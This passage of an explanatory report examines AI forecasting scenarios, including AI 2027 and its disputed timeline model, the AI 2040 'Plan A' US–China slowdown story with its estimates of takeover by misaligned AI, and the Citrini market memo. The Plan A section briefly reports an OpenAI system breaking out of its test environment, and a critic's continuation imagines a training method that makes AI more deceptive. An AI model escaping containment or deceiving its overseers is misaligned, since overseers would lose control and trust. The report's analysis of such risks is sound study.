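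Kokotajlo and colleagues defend their detail by saying that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague". Critics can check a prediction that has a date. Marcus, for example, doubted that AI agents would be of great help to AI researchers by the end of 2025, an objection he could make because the story had set a date. According to Kokotajlo, AI was writing huge amounts of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI by August 2026. Two people who have each written a dated scenario can also find the first event they disagree about and wait to see who is right.

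Working through events in order can also correct the writer's own thinking. While drafting an earlier, unpublished scenario this way at OpenAI, Kokotajlo realised for the first time that companies falling behind in the race would have a motive to call for safety regulation, because it would slow the leader.

This is a good defence of the dates and the politics, where AI 2027 is specific. It is a weaker defence of the breakthroughs that turn Agent-2 into Agent-4, because a critic can't check a mechanism that the scenario leaves vague. Kokotajlo also says the story differs from fiction because the group settled the events before Alexander made them entertaining. If so, the group didn't choose the events for their entertainment value, but vivid prose can still make readers think the events more probable than the group does.

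Marcus also argues that *AI 2027* may speed up the race it warns about, because talk of imminent AGI helps AI companies raise money and talk of conflict between the US and China strengthens the hawks in both countries. Kokotajlo says the worry about fundraising keeps him up at night "a bit". He expects companies to cite *AI 2027* to investors, but thinks they would find another justification without it. He also thinks the public needs the warning, though neither he nor Marcus measures the story's effect on the race.

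Collecting more scenarios is one way to avoid relying on a single vivid story. The AI Futures Project held a contest for rival scenarios but received only about 15 entries, and Kokotajlo thought most of them were very low quality.

### Scenario scrutiny

In the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025), Kokotajlo and his colleague Joshua Turner proposed using the same method to test policies. They ask anyone who recommends a policy to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning everyone has already done whatever best serves their interests. If a government in the story keeps a promise it would benefit from breaking, the writer has to explain why.

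They had caught a mistake of their own this way. In the story they were then preparing, the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has an AI that can outdo the best programmers. While writing it, they noticed that neither country could trust the pause without technology to check that the other was complying. Much of this technology didn't exist yet, so the treaty assumed something that the rest of the story ruled out. They added a crash programme to develop the technology several steps earlier in the story, and it became one of their policy priorities.

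Another example is the proposal to make AI companies legally liable for the harm they cause. Turner and Kokotajlo place this policy in the world of *AI 2027*, when OpenBrain must choose between an AI it doesn't trust and losing its lead to China. Liability makes no difference there, but they chose a world in which the danger comes from a race between countries. A lawyer who mainly fears that criminals will misuse AI would choose another world, in which courts still have time to act and liability might work well. Turner and Kokotajlo accept this, and argue that the two sides would then at least be discussing which world is more likely.

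Passing the test doesn't show that a policy is good. Turner and Kokotajlo compare the story to a builder's blueprint, which a client should require with a bid but which isn't enough to win the contract. They also warn that a scenario can make its writer overconfident, and that probabilities are awkward to include in a story, as in "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI".

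A further weakness is that the same person invents the policy and the obstacles to it. War games are a harsher test because someone else plays the opponent. Kokotajlo's example is a Japanese rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which the officer playing the Americans ambushed the Japanese fleet from the north and destroyed it. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know the fleet was coming. The Americans did know, and they won the real battle with an ambush.

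### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project published the finished story in July 2026. *AI 2040*, the post announcing it, describes Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the story's rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). America is wise "by narrative fiat" and makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it would benefit.

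The story needs roughly the following steps, in this order.

| When | What must go right | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 2028–29 | American leaders decide to end the race and offer China a deal | Stipulated |
| 2029 | China accepts | Argued: China has similar fears, and it is losing the race, so a tie would suit it |
| 2029 | Each country finds nearly all of the other's AI chips and can check their use | Argued in detail |
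| 2029–30 | Other countries join, and companies open their AI research to public view | Argued: countries that join share in the technology and the wealth |
| 2030–35 | Regulators control the pace of progress, and the deal survives | Argued: a country that breaks the deal loses its new data centres |
| From 2032 | Politicians share out the enormous new wealth | Mostly stipulated: trustworthy AI advisers help to create the political will |
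| 2035–40 | People safely contain AI as able as top experts and use it to solve alignment | Containment argued; success thought probable |
| 2040 | People judge correctly that they can trust AI, and hand over some powers | The need for proof argued; the date chosen partly for the story's sake |

The authors put the most effort into the steps that involve China. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Only a few factories can make them, and the buildings that house them are too large to hide. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Monitoring devices in the data centres would then let each government see what the other was doing, though Alexander says these would take another year or two to develop.

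AI 2040 proposes that America build its new data centres in Mongolia and that China build its own in Canada, to help the deal between them survive. If the deal collapsed, each country could easily seize the other's machines, so the owners would destroy them first. Neither side would then have extra computing power to restart the race. The proposal is odd, but it meets the scenario's own standard because it gives each government a selfish reason to behave as the story requires.

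They offer no such reason for the first step. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". A recommendation can legitimately assume this, just as a doctor explaining what a drug does may assume that the patient takes it. But every later step depends on this one, and Hamamoto reports that five of the authors put the chance of Plan A at between 3% and 15%. Kokotajlo raised his own figure from 15% to 18% after an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment in July 2026. He told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that it was still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

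Hamamoto also gives Lifland's estimates of what would follow if the United States attempted each plan. Under Plan A, he puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72% and the chance of a "great future" at 42%. Under Plan D, an all-out race, the chances are 25% and 10%. Plan A is much the better choice on these figures, but the authors think the race is more likely to happen, at 25% to 50%. Multiplying the chance of each plan by Lifland's chance of a great future under it gives about a 1% to 6% chance of reaching a great future through Plan A and about 2.5% to 5% through the race. These results are rough, because they combine one author's estimates with those of several. Still, they suggest that a great future is no more likely to come about through Plan A, as it does in the story, than through the race.

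Lifland's 72% leaves a 28% chance of takeover even under Plan A. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, had estimated the risk at only 7% for a similar ten-year plan, according to the abstract of Greenblatt (2025). In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo gives about 15% for total catastrophe and says that, all things considered, he does not expect people to solve the problems in time. The story's hopeful tone is therefore weak evidence of what its authors expect.

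### What critics of Plan A found

Several critics tested the plan by continuing the story. In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper on a new training method, which its lenient national regulator approves. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because a data centre in the ocean was harming fish. By the time they look into the Indian model, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that the method may make AI more deceptive, but the president is busy with a war. The controls fail even though no government needs to act maliciously. The reader would rather destroy the factories that make advanced chips, since governments can control physical objects more easily than ideas. Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but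 that a secret AI project would then give its owner a larger advantage.

Another reader objected to the requirement to publish research. The reader argued that if someone discovered a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, publication would spread it everywhere, and controlling large data centres would no longer help. Kokotajlo answered that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI is safe. The two disagree about whether such a method exists and how soon researchers would find it, which nobody yet knows.

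The politics the story stipulates also drew objections. A reader of the announcement doubted that American politicians would come to see AI mainly as a race with China, and asked why a worried government wouldn't take over the AI companies, an option the story leaves out. Kokotajlo now regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China. He thinks serious regulation at home would be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. He also concedes that the story may reinforce a harmful idea of a race with China, as the researcher Richard Ngo argues. Algorism objects that people in Plan A constantly judge the AI but almost never judge one another. This is a natural result of the rule that American leaders make only good choices.

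The plan also has a downside if AI develops more slowly than expected. Alexander writes that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and "none of this really matters". A commenter on Astral Codex Ten disagreed, because in that world the treaty would delay useful inventions for no reason. The story can't show this downside, since it begins in a world where an intelligence explosion is coming.

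Some of these objections concern details that aren't essential to the central idea. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal, "an old and simple idea". A reader can find such a deal promising and still reject the Mongolian data centres.

### Amodei's two essays

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei set the dangers aside and described the benefits. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) quotes several of them, including the "elimination of most cancer", the prevention of Alzheimer's disease and a doubling of the human lifespan. Kokotajlo complains that Amodei didn't say when these things would happen or how anyone would align the AI. He summarizes the essay as "Assume we do, then here's all the cool stuff". Sun liked the early parts but found the later ones on institutions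 and democracy less reassuring, because Amodei seemed unsure there whether things would go well.

An essay about benefits can fairly assume that people survive to enjoy them, and Plan A makes the same kind of assumption. But Plan A also proposes steps toward safety that critics can challenge one by one, while *Machines of Loving Grace* begins with the dangers already handled. Its claims are therefore conditional, and a reader who wants to know how likely the benefits are must estimate the chance that people handle the dangers. If she puts that chance at 60%, and thinks an end to most cancer is 80% likely if they succeed, her overall figure should be 48%.

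*Machines of Loving Grace* focuses on the benefits of AI, and Amodei took up the dangers separately in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Dividing the subject lets an author treat each half properly, but someone who reads only one essay gets a lopsided picture. Even someone who reads both has to work out how the dangers change the odds of the benefits.

### The authors' positions

Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so he gains if people expect great things from it. He might also gain from warnings, if Marcus is right that talk of imminent and powerful AI attracts investors. His position gives readers a reason to check both essays, but they can't tell from it whether either one is slanted.

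The AI Futures Project has interests of its own. According to Hamamoto, it gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large donor, and people pay attention to its forecasts partly because they are alarming. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in a public dispute, and his reputation as a forecaster rests largely on a scenario he wrote in 2021. None of this makes his arguments wrong, and he publishes his probabilities and revises them in both directions, which makes any bias easier to detect.

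The wish to persuade Washington shaped Plan A more visibly. Kokotajlo says the group wrote so much about the race with China because policymakers already think in those terms. Alexander reports that they moved the division of the galaxies out of the main text because they feared it would put off officials. In the story, Americans receive far larger payments from the new wealth than foreigners do, which the group describes as "a concession to political reality". Readers of the main text alone will find the plan less strange than the group expects the future to be.

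Alexander also points out that the slowdown, which suits people who fear AI, would still bring economic growth of more than 100% a year and a cure for cancer by 2035. That should please those who want AI to move faster, though he says the team didn't aim for this appeal to both sides. The growth figures come from the team's own economic model, and the team admits it is uncertain about them. Alexander puts the yearly payment to each citizen at $1.6 million in 2035, while Hamamoto, working from a later version, gives about $1 million. These projected benefits deserve an especially careful check because they are the part of the plan most likely to win over opponents.

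## The growth curve behind AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has an AI by March 2027 that can do any coding task its best engineers can do, but faster and more cheaply. An appendix, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), supports this date with a computer model. Lifland and Jurkovic extended a trend in the difficulty of the software tasks that AI can complete until it reached what they call a "superhuman coder". Much of the dispute over the model is about the shape of the curve they used to extend the trend.

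### How METR measures the time horizon

The trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of software tasks and ran AI systems on the same tasks. A task's length is the average time taken by the people who completed it. For each AI, METR fits a curve that shows how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter, because AI is more reliable on short tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues noted that the best systems' horizons had been doubling every seven months, and that this growth may have sped up since 2024.

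A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, not how long it can work on its own. It also averages over uneven abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cites GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can grade the answers. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee could do in two hours. An eight-hour horizon therefore wouldn't mean AI could do an experienced programmer's daily work.

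### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic define a superhuman coder as an AI that would let a company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI coders as it has human research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. They built two models to forecast when one would be developed. The simpler model extends METR's trend directly, and most of the dispute is about that model.

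The growth curve behind AI 2027 starts at 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Jurkovic guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of full-time work. Lifland guessed 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. They set the horizon's doubling time at 4.5 months, between the seven months METR had found for 2019–2025 and the 3.5 months it had found since 2024. Their simulation also added about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one month because companies have better AI than they have released, and sped up progress as AI began to help with research. They ran it many times with values drawn from their ranges, and both got a median of 2027 for the superhuman coder.

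Lifland gave a 45% chance that the horizon would grow exponentially, 45% that it would grow superexponentially, and 10% that it would grow slower than exponentially. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. If H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ the doubling time and t the time elapsed, the horizon is

H = H₀ · 2^(t/T₀).

With H₀ = 15 minutes and T₀ = 4.5 months, 36 months bring eight doublings. The horizon grows 256-fold, to 64 hours.

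"Superexponential" can mean any growth faster than exponential. Lifland and Jurkovic made each doubling take 10% less time than the last, so the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. They described this rule only in words. The equation for the horizon comes from their most thorough critic, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym: titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. If α is the reduction per doubling, here 0.1, then n doublings take

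t = T₀ · (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = T₀ · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1.

Solving for n and putting it into H = H₀ · 2ⁿ gives

H = H₀ · (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)).

After 36 months the bracket is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the exponent is about −6.58, so the horizon has grown about 39,700-fold, to about 9,900 hours, or five years of full-time work. On the exponential curve it would be 64 hours.

### Why the starting point barely matters

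The bracket shrinks to zero at t = T₀/α, which is 45 months. The doublings become so short that infinitely many of them fit into that time, and the horizon becomes infinite. After that, the formula gives meaningless answers. H₀ doesn't appear in T₀/α, so the time is 45 months whether the starting horizon is 15 minutes or a nanosecond.

The table shows how long each curve takes to reach a target, without the adjustments for cost, unreleased AI and faster research. A work-year is 2,000 hours.

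| Starting horizon | Target horizon | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years of work (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years of work | 234 months | 45 months |

Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the exponential curve by more than 13 years, but the superexponential curve by only eight months. titotal reports that a Reddit user tried this in the full simulation, which mixes several kinds of curve. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

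METR's best-known result, AI's current time horizon, hardly affects the forecast date on the superexponential curve, so the forecast is less anchored in evidence than METR's graph makes it seem. The date depends on T₀, which comes partly from METR's data, and on α, which was a guess. The horizon would become infinite after 90 months if α were 5%, and after 30 months if it were 15%.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in late 2025, says it is a mistake to change the starting horizon alone. If doublings get faster as AI improves, a much weaker AI must also have a much longer doubling time, so the whole curve should shift to the right. By that rule, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would take about 163 years to reach an infinite horizon. This deals with the absurd example, but the date still depends on α. The published simulation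 also didn't link the starting horizon to the doubling time in this way, so a user who entered a different horizon would not have got the shifted curve.

### The errors and the corrections

titotal objected that α was exactly 10% in every run, although most other inputs had ranges. Lifland had already given it a range in an update of May 2025, which moved the median by only one month. A small change in the median doesn't make α unimportant, because a range that extends both ways can leave the middle of a forecast in place while making very early and very late dates more likely.

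Running the model backwards, titotal found a more damaging error. The model implied that help from AI had made AI progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. The authors traced the mismatch to a bug. They had assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Halfway between the two, the code used a multiplier of 3.06 instead of the 1.87 Lifland had intended. Fixing this bug alone delayed the median forecast by nine months.

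titotal also found that a graph on the *AI 2027* website did not come from the simulation. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. It left out METR's two earliest data points and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Scott Alexander had nonetheless called a version of it "AI 2027's prediction", and he and Kokotajlo had cited new AI results that fell near the line as support. The authors apologised, and said they had since found another bug in the graph. They added that its line rose faster in 2025 than the simulation's typical path, so the new results would have looked like stronger support for short timelines if they had used the real model. That may be right about the direction of the evidence, but readers who checked new results against the graph were still not testing the model.

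In the second, more complex model, the forecasters fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. The curve suggested that AI would match the best humans on those tasks in 2026. However, the simulation instead used date ranges that the two forecasters had each chosen, which were wider and differed from each other. The curve also depended on a guess that scores would level off at about 2.0. Matching the best humans required a score of 1.5, so with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never have reached that level. The forecasters defend adjusting a fitted curve by judgement, and point out that the appendix listed their own ranges. But they agree that the explanation was unclear and that the RE-Bench step served little purpose, and they have dropped that step.

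The project paid $500 each to two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson. The corrections, together with a few small changes the authors made themselves, moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The authors call such revisions normal in a young field, and 30% is still a serious possibility. But the original median was 28 months away in April 2025, so the changes nearly doubled the expected wait.

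### The case for superexponential growth

The AI 2027 team still defends superexponential growth. They now think they should have given it a probability higher than 45%, though they agree that their original reasons were underdeveloped.

They withdrew one of those reasons, which was that companies had been waiting less time before releasing a finished AI. The appendix had counted this shrinking delay as evidence for superexponential growth, but titotal pointed out that it is evidence against it. If a company finishes one AI and waits seven months to release it, then finishes a better one and waits only one month, the release dates are six months closer together than the inventions were, so progress looks faster than it is.

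Another reason was the faster pace since 2024. titotal replied that this could be a one-off gain from training AI on multi-step tasks, or a new but steady rate. The authors agree that the faster pace is weak evidence. titotal also fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Past data cannot show which curve is right, so the case has to rest on arguments about how AI develops.

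The AI 2027 forecast now relies on two such arguments. The first is that long tasks depend on a common set of skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a one-month project has most of what it needs for a two-month one. titotal doubts this, because an amateur with tutorials can often do a week-long job, while a year-long job takes someone with years of experience. Today's AI also learns from examples, and there are fewer examples of long projects.

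The second argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because there would be no length at which it became unreliable. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the trend must bend upwards before such an AI arrives. The logic is sound if such an AI does arrive, and METR's 2025 paper made the same point. But the argument doesn't show when the bend begins. Over a 15-year period, growth could stay exponential until the last year. The authors think a late bend is less likely than a gradual one.

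Lifland expects doublings to become substantially easier once tasks take weeks or months. Nobody can check this yet, because METR warns that its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. For shorter tasks, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Longer tasks were steadily harder for AI, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly increased. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On the superexponential curve, by contrast, the second tenfold increase takes about 30% less time than the first. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Doublings might still get easier at lengths that METR can't measure, but there is no sign of it in the data so far.

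### Can a flawed model guide decisions?

titotal's main complaint was about how people used the model. In titotal's view, nobody should base life decisions on "shoddy toy models", and people should choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

The authors reply that decisions often depend on when AGI will arrive, whether or not people give a date. Law school, for example, is expensive now and pays off over a whole career. A student who ignores AGI as too speculative is in effect assuming it is far away, while one who avoids long commitments because the future is uncertain is assuming it may be near. A third student might put the chance of AGI arriving before graduation at 10% and decide the degree is still worthwhile. They say the alternative to a model is "vibes", and that "vibes+modeling" is better than vibes alone.

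In the comments on titotal's post, Ben West asked which less shoddy model people should use instead. Another commenter, JWS, replied that a bad model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's prediction that the Soviet economy would overtake America's. JWS also cited *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that people used to justify austerity in Europe before critics found a spreadsheet error in it. A third commenter, Gregory Lewis, suggested using many models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving the one behind *AI 2027* very little weight.

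The student in the law school example needs a probability, but a model isn't the only way to get one. Lifland's overall median was 2030, later than either of his models gave, because he expected factors they left out to cause delays. He later said 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date, so in this case his judgement corrected the model. But the model was more useful for exposing his assumptions to criticism than for producing a date, because nobody could have found the bug in his reasoning if he had published only his judgement.

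A rough model can still be enough for some decisions. A government that would prepare for a superhuman coder if the chance were 55% would probably also prepare if it were 30%. The errors would matter more if the right figure were 3%, and someone who rejects the model's assumptions can't use it to rule that out. titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted METR's data, with superhuman coders arriving in less than a year, in ten years or never. The authors agreed that very different curves can fit the data and said they liked that part of the critique.

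### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both models with a single one, which its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes in three stages. In the first, AI takes over all of a leading company's coding. In the second, its "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, improves until it matches the best human researcher's. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself, either in an accelerating explosion or more slowly, at a pace set by growth in computing power.

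The new model starts its simulations in 2012, so its builders can compare them with what happened. It accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as research advances, which the old model left out. It also includes the computing power that experiments need, and slower growth in computing power and staff. When each input is set to its median and both models assume superexponential growth, a superhuman coder arrives about five years later in the new model than in the old one. About two of those years come from a smaller estimate of how much AI will speed up research before it can do all the coding. The rest come in roughly equal parts from the limits on experiments, slower growth in computing power and staff, and new estimates of other inputs.

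Allowing for slower growth in computing power improves the forecast. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that, under OpenAI's projections of its computing power, AI would reach a one-month time horizon, at an 80% success rate, seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

The first stage still depends on METR's trend and on how much easier each doubling gets. Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing the second setting alone could move the forecast for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. Assuming purely exponential growth while keeping Kokotajlo's other settings delays the forecast by five years. Kokotajlo said he was "quite nervous" about relying so heavily on the trend, and didn't know whether full automation would need an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years.

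The measurements have problems too. METR (2026) reports that its expanded task set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or longer, up from 14, but that is still a small number for judging the best systems. A separate analysis by METR (2026) suggests that correcting errors in the human times could lower the best systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range from no change to 60%.

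Kwa also objected that the new model has 33 adjustable inputs, which makes it hard to understand and easy to fit too closely to past data. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents an alternative with eight inputs that doesn't use time horizons. Its median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, which suggests that forecasts of rapid automation don't depend entirely on the superexponential curve. But this support is only partly independent, because Kwa based the simpler model on the larger one. Kwa also spent about 15 hours on it and chose its inputs mostly by educated guesswork.

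By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that their own time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other ways of estimating when AI will automate coding. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue growth. The other, which they prefer, uses "coding uplift", or how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. All three methods gave similar dates, but the same people chose the inputs for each.

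Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that coding is fully automated at an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. Raising the target to 32 adds only about four months, so the uncertain end point matters much less than it did for time horizons, and less than the starting point. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's own staff gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other figures unchanged, full automation takes about 33 months from an uplift of 1.2 and about 13 months from an uplift of 4.

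## The Citrini memo: a scenario that its authors did not call a prediction

*AI 2027* tries to estimate when AI will automate programming. Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026) assumes rapid automation and describes what it might do to the economy. Citrini Research, an investment research firm in New York, published the piece on its website on 22 February 2026. James Van Geelen, the firm's chief executive, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor, wrote it, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. It takes the form of a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its peak of October 2026.

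### From cheap software to unpaid mortgages

The story begins with coding agents, AI systems that write software on their own. In 2026 companies realise they could use them to copy much of the software they rent, and they demand discounts. One buyer gets 30% off by threatening to build a replacement. The software companies then fire staff and spend part of the savings on AI. Their customers are firing people too, and a customer that cuts 15% of its workforce also cancels 15% of its licences.

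In the scenario, consumers have AI agents that compare prices for them by early 2027. The delivery company DoorDash loses business to dozens of cheap rivals, estate agents' commissions collapse, and shoppers' agents find ways around credit card fees. Fired office workers take worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year now drives for Uber for $45,000. Because high earners do so much of the country's spending, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts spending on non-essentials by 3–4%. Companies that sell to consumers respond to weak sales by replacing more workers with AI.

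The trouble then spreads to private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. These funds had lent heavily to software companies, expecting the companies' subscribers to keep paying. Life insurers hold much of the debt, and when borrowers start to default, regulators make the insurers raise more capital or sell assets in a falling market. By June 2028, homeowners with excellent credit records are missing mortgage payments in San Francisco, Seattle and a few other cities. There is no full mortgage crisis yet, but if one comes, the fictional analysts expect the fall in shares to reach 57%.

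| Date in the memo | Event | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Companies replace office workers with AI | AI does the work reliably, and computing power stays cheap |
| Early 2027 | Consumer spending weakens | People who gain from AI don't spend enough to make up for those who lose |
| By mid-2027 | A recession begins, and companies buy more AI | Interest rate cuts and government payments do too little or come too late |
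| Late 2027 | Software loans default and shares crash | Lenders and insurers can't absorb the losses |
| 2028 | Reliable borrowers miss mortgage payments | They can't find work that covers their debts |

The 38% fall starts from a peak that the S&P 500 had not yet reached. The index stood at about 6,850 in the week of publication, and in the scenario it climbs to nearly 8,000 before falling. Someone who had held shares since February 2026 would therefore have lost about 28%.

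### What moved the market

On Monday, 23 February, the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell by more than 800 points, and the S&P 500 fell by about 1%. Among the companies in the memo, American Express and DoorDash each lost about 7%, and Mastercard lost nearly 6%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first market dip that a self-published work of fiction helped cause.

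Investors had other reasons to be nervous. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, points out that the Supreme Court had just ruled most of President Trump's tariffs illegal, that Trump had responded with new ones, and that people feared an American attack on Iran. Moore, Dequadros and Puckette (2026), in *CIO Weekly Bulletin*, a note from the bank Citi, expected worries about private credit's loans to software companies to continue. Software shares had also been falling for some time, and on 11 February Citrini (2026) had described a sell-off in which the mere possibility of competition from AI brought prices down.

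Tariffs and Iran might explain why the whole market fell, but they don't obviously explain why American Express fell seven times as far as the index. That pattern fits the memo better. However, investors might already have considered the companies Citrini chose vulnerable to AI, so a general fear of AI could have lowered many of the same share prices. A researcher could try to isolate the memo's effect by comparing the companies it named with similar ones it left out. This is harder because the memo appeared while the market was closed, and Monday's prices reflected a whole weekend of news.

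Noah Smith, an economist, doubts that the memo told investors anything new. In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, he asks whether the people who follow Visa and Mastercard for a living had really never thought about AI before. He contrasts the memo with recent announcements by Anthropic, which had moved other shares but contained news about what AI could do. IBM, for example, fell after Anthropic showed that its AI could handle COBOL, an old programming language. Smith suspects that traders read the memo, got scared and sold the shares it named. DoorDash supports his view, because programmers could copy its app long before AI, but its profits depend on the size of its network, which a coding agent can't copy.

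The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) took the market's reaction as a sign that nobody knows how the next few years will go. He may be right, but a fall in share prices is weak evidence about how likely the scenario is, especially if fear of the scenario helped cause the fall.

### The missing brakes

Citrini describes the cycle of layoffs, weak spending and more layoffs as "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake". (Engineers would call it a positive feedback loop, because it amplifies a change.) Brian Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, replies that the brake is "called prices". If AI lets companies produce more, prices fall and people buy more. He accepts that economies sometimes fall into self-reinforcing panics, but thinks anyone who predicts one has to explain why falling prices wouldn't stop it, and that Citrini never does.

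One of the memo's examples shows the gap. A company used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Of the $30 million its workers have lost, AI suppliers receive $15 million, and the company can use the other $15 million to pay shareholders or lower its prices. Suppose the workers would have spent 90% of the $30 million, and the new recipients spend 60%. Total spending then falls by $9 million, a third of the $27 million that the workers would have spent. If the recipients spend more than 90%, perhaps by building data centres, total spending rises.

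The memo calls the missing money "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches the wider economy. But every dollar of output is income for somebody, so Citrini needs to explain why the new owners of that income neither spend nor invest enough of it. The memo is also unclear about how much output there is. It describes a recession in 2027, in which output shrinks, and later says "the output is still there". Smith complains that without an explicit economic model, readers can't tell what Citrini is assuming.

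Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published its own rebuttal to the memo on 24 February. In *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Frank Flight (2026) argued that a technology can improve much faster than businesses adopt it, that employers were advertising more jobs for software engineers, and that higher productivity raises incomes overall. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports the firm's conclusion that the real crisis is ignorance of basic economics. Limited computing power could also slow the replacement of workers. If every company tried to replace its office staff within two years, demand for chips might push up the price of AI until some workers were cheaper again.

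The memo makes a stronger case on debt. Krugman thinks AI could cause a recession if the people and companies it harms owe so much that they must cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs, but he sees no evidence of this. Citrini suggests who those debtors might be: software companies that borrowed from private funds, and professionals with large mortgages. Lower prices wouldn't help them much, because their monthly payments would stay the same while their incomes fell. Moore and colleagues confirm that private credit has a concentrated exposure to software, but they describe its fundamentals as stable and expect defaults to rise only gradually, so in February 2026 this weakness was far from a crisis.

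Governments could also act. Smith writes in his subtitle that if AI does crash the economy, "we know how to deal with it". Central banks can cut interest rates, and governments can send people money. Lower rates can support spending even if, as the memo objects, they won't make human work valuable again. The memo's better objection is political. In its scenario, tax revenue falls just as more people need help, and politicians argue about who should pay. Even a 5% chance of disaster because the government acted too late would be worth worrying about.

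### Evidence and precedent

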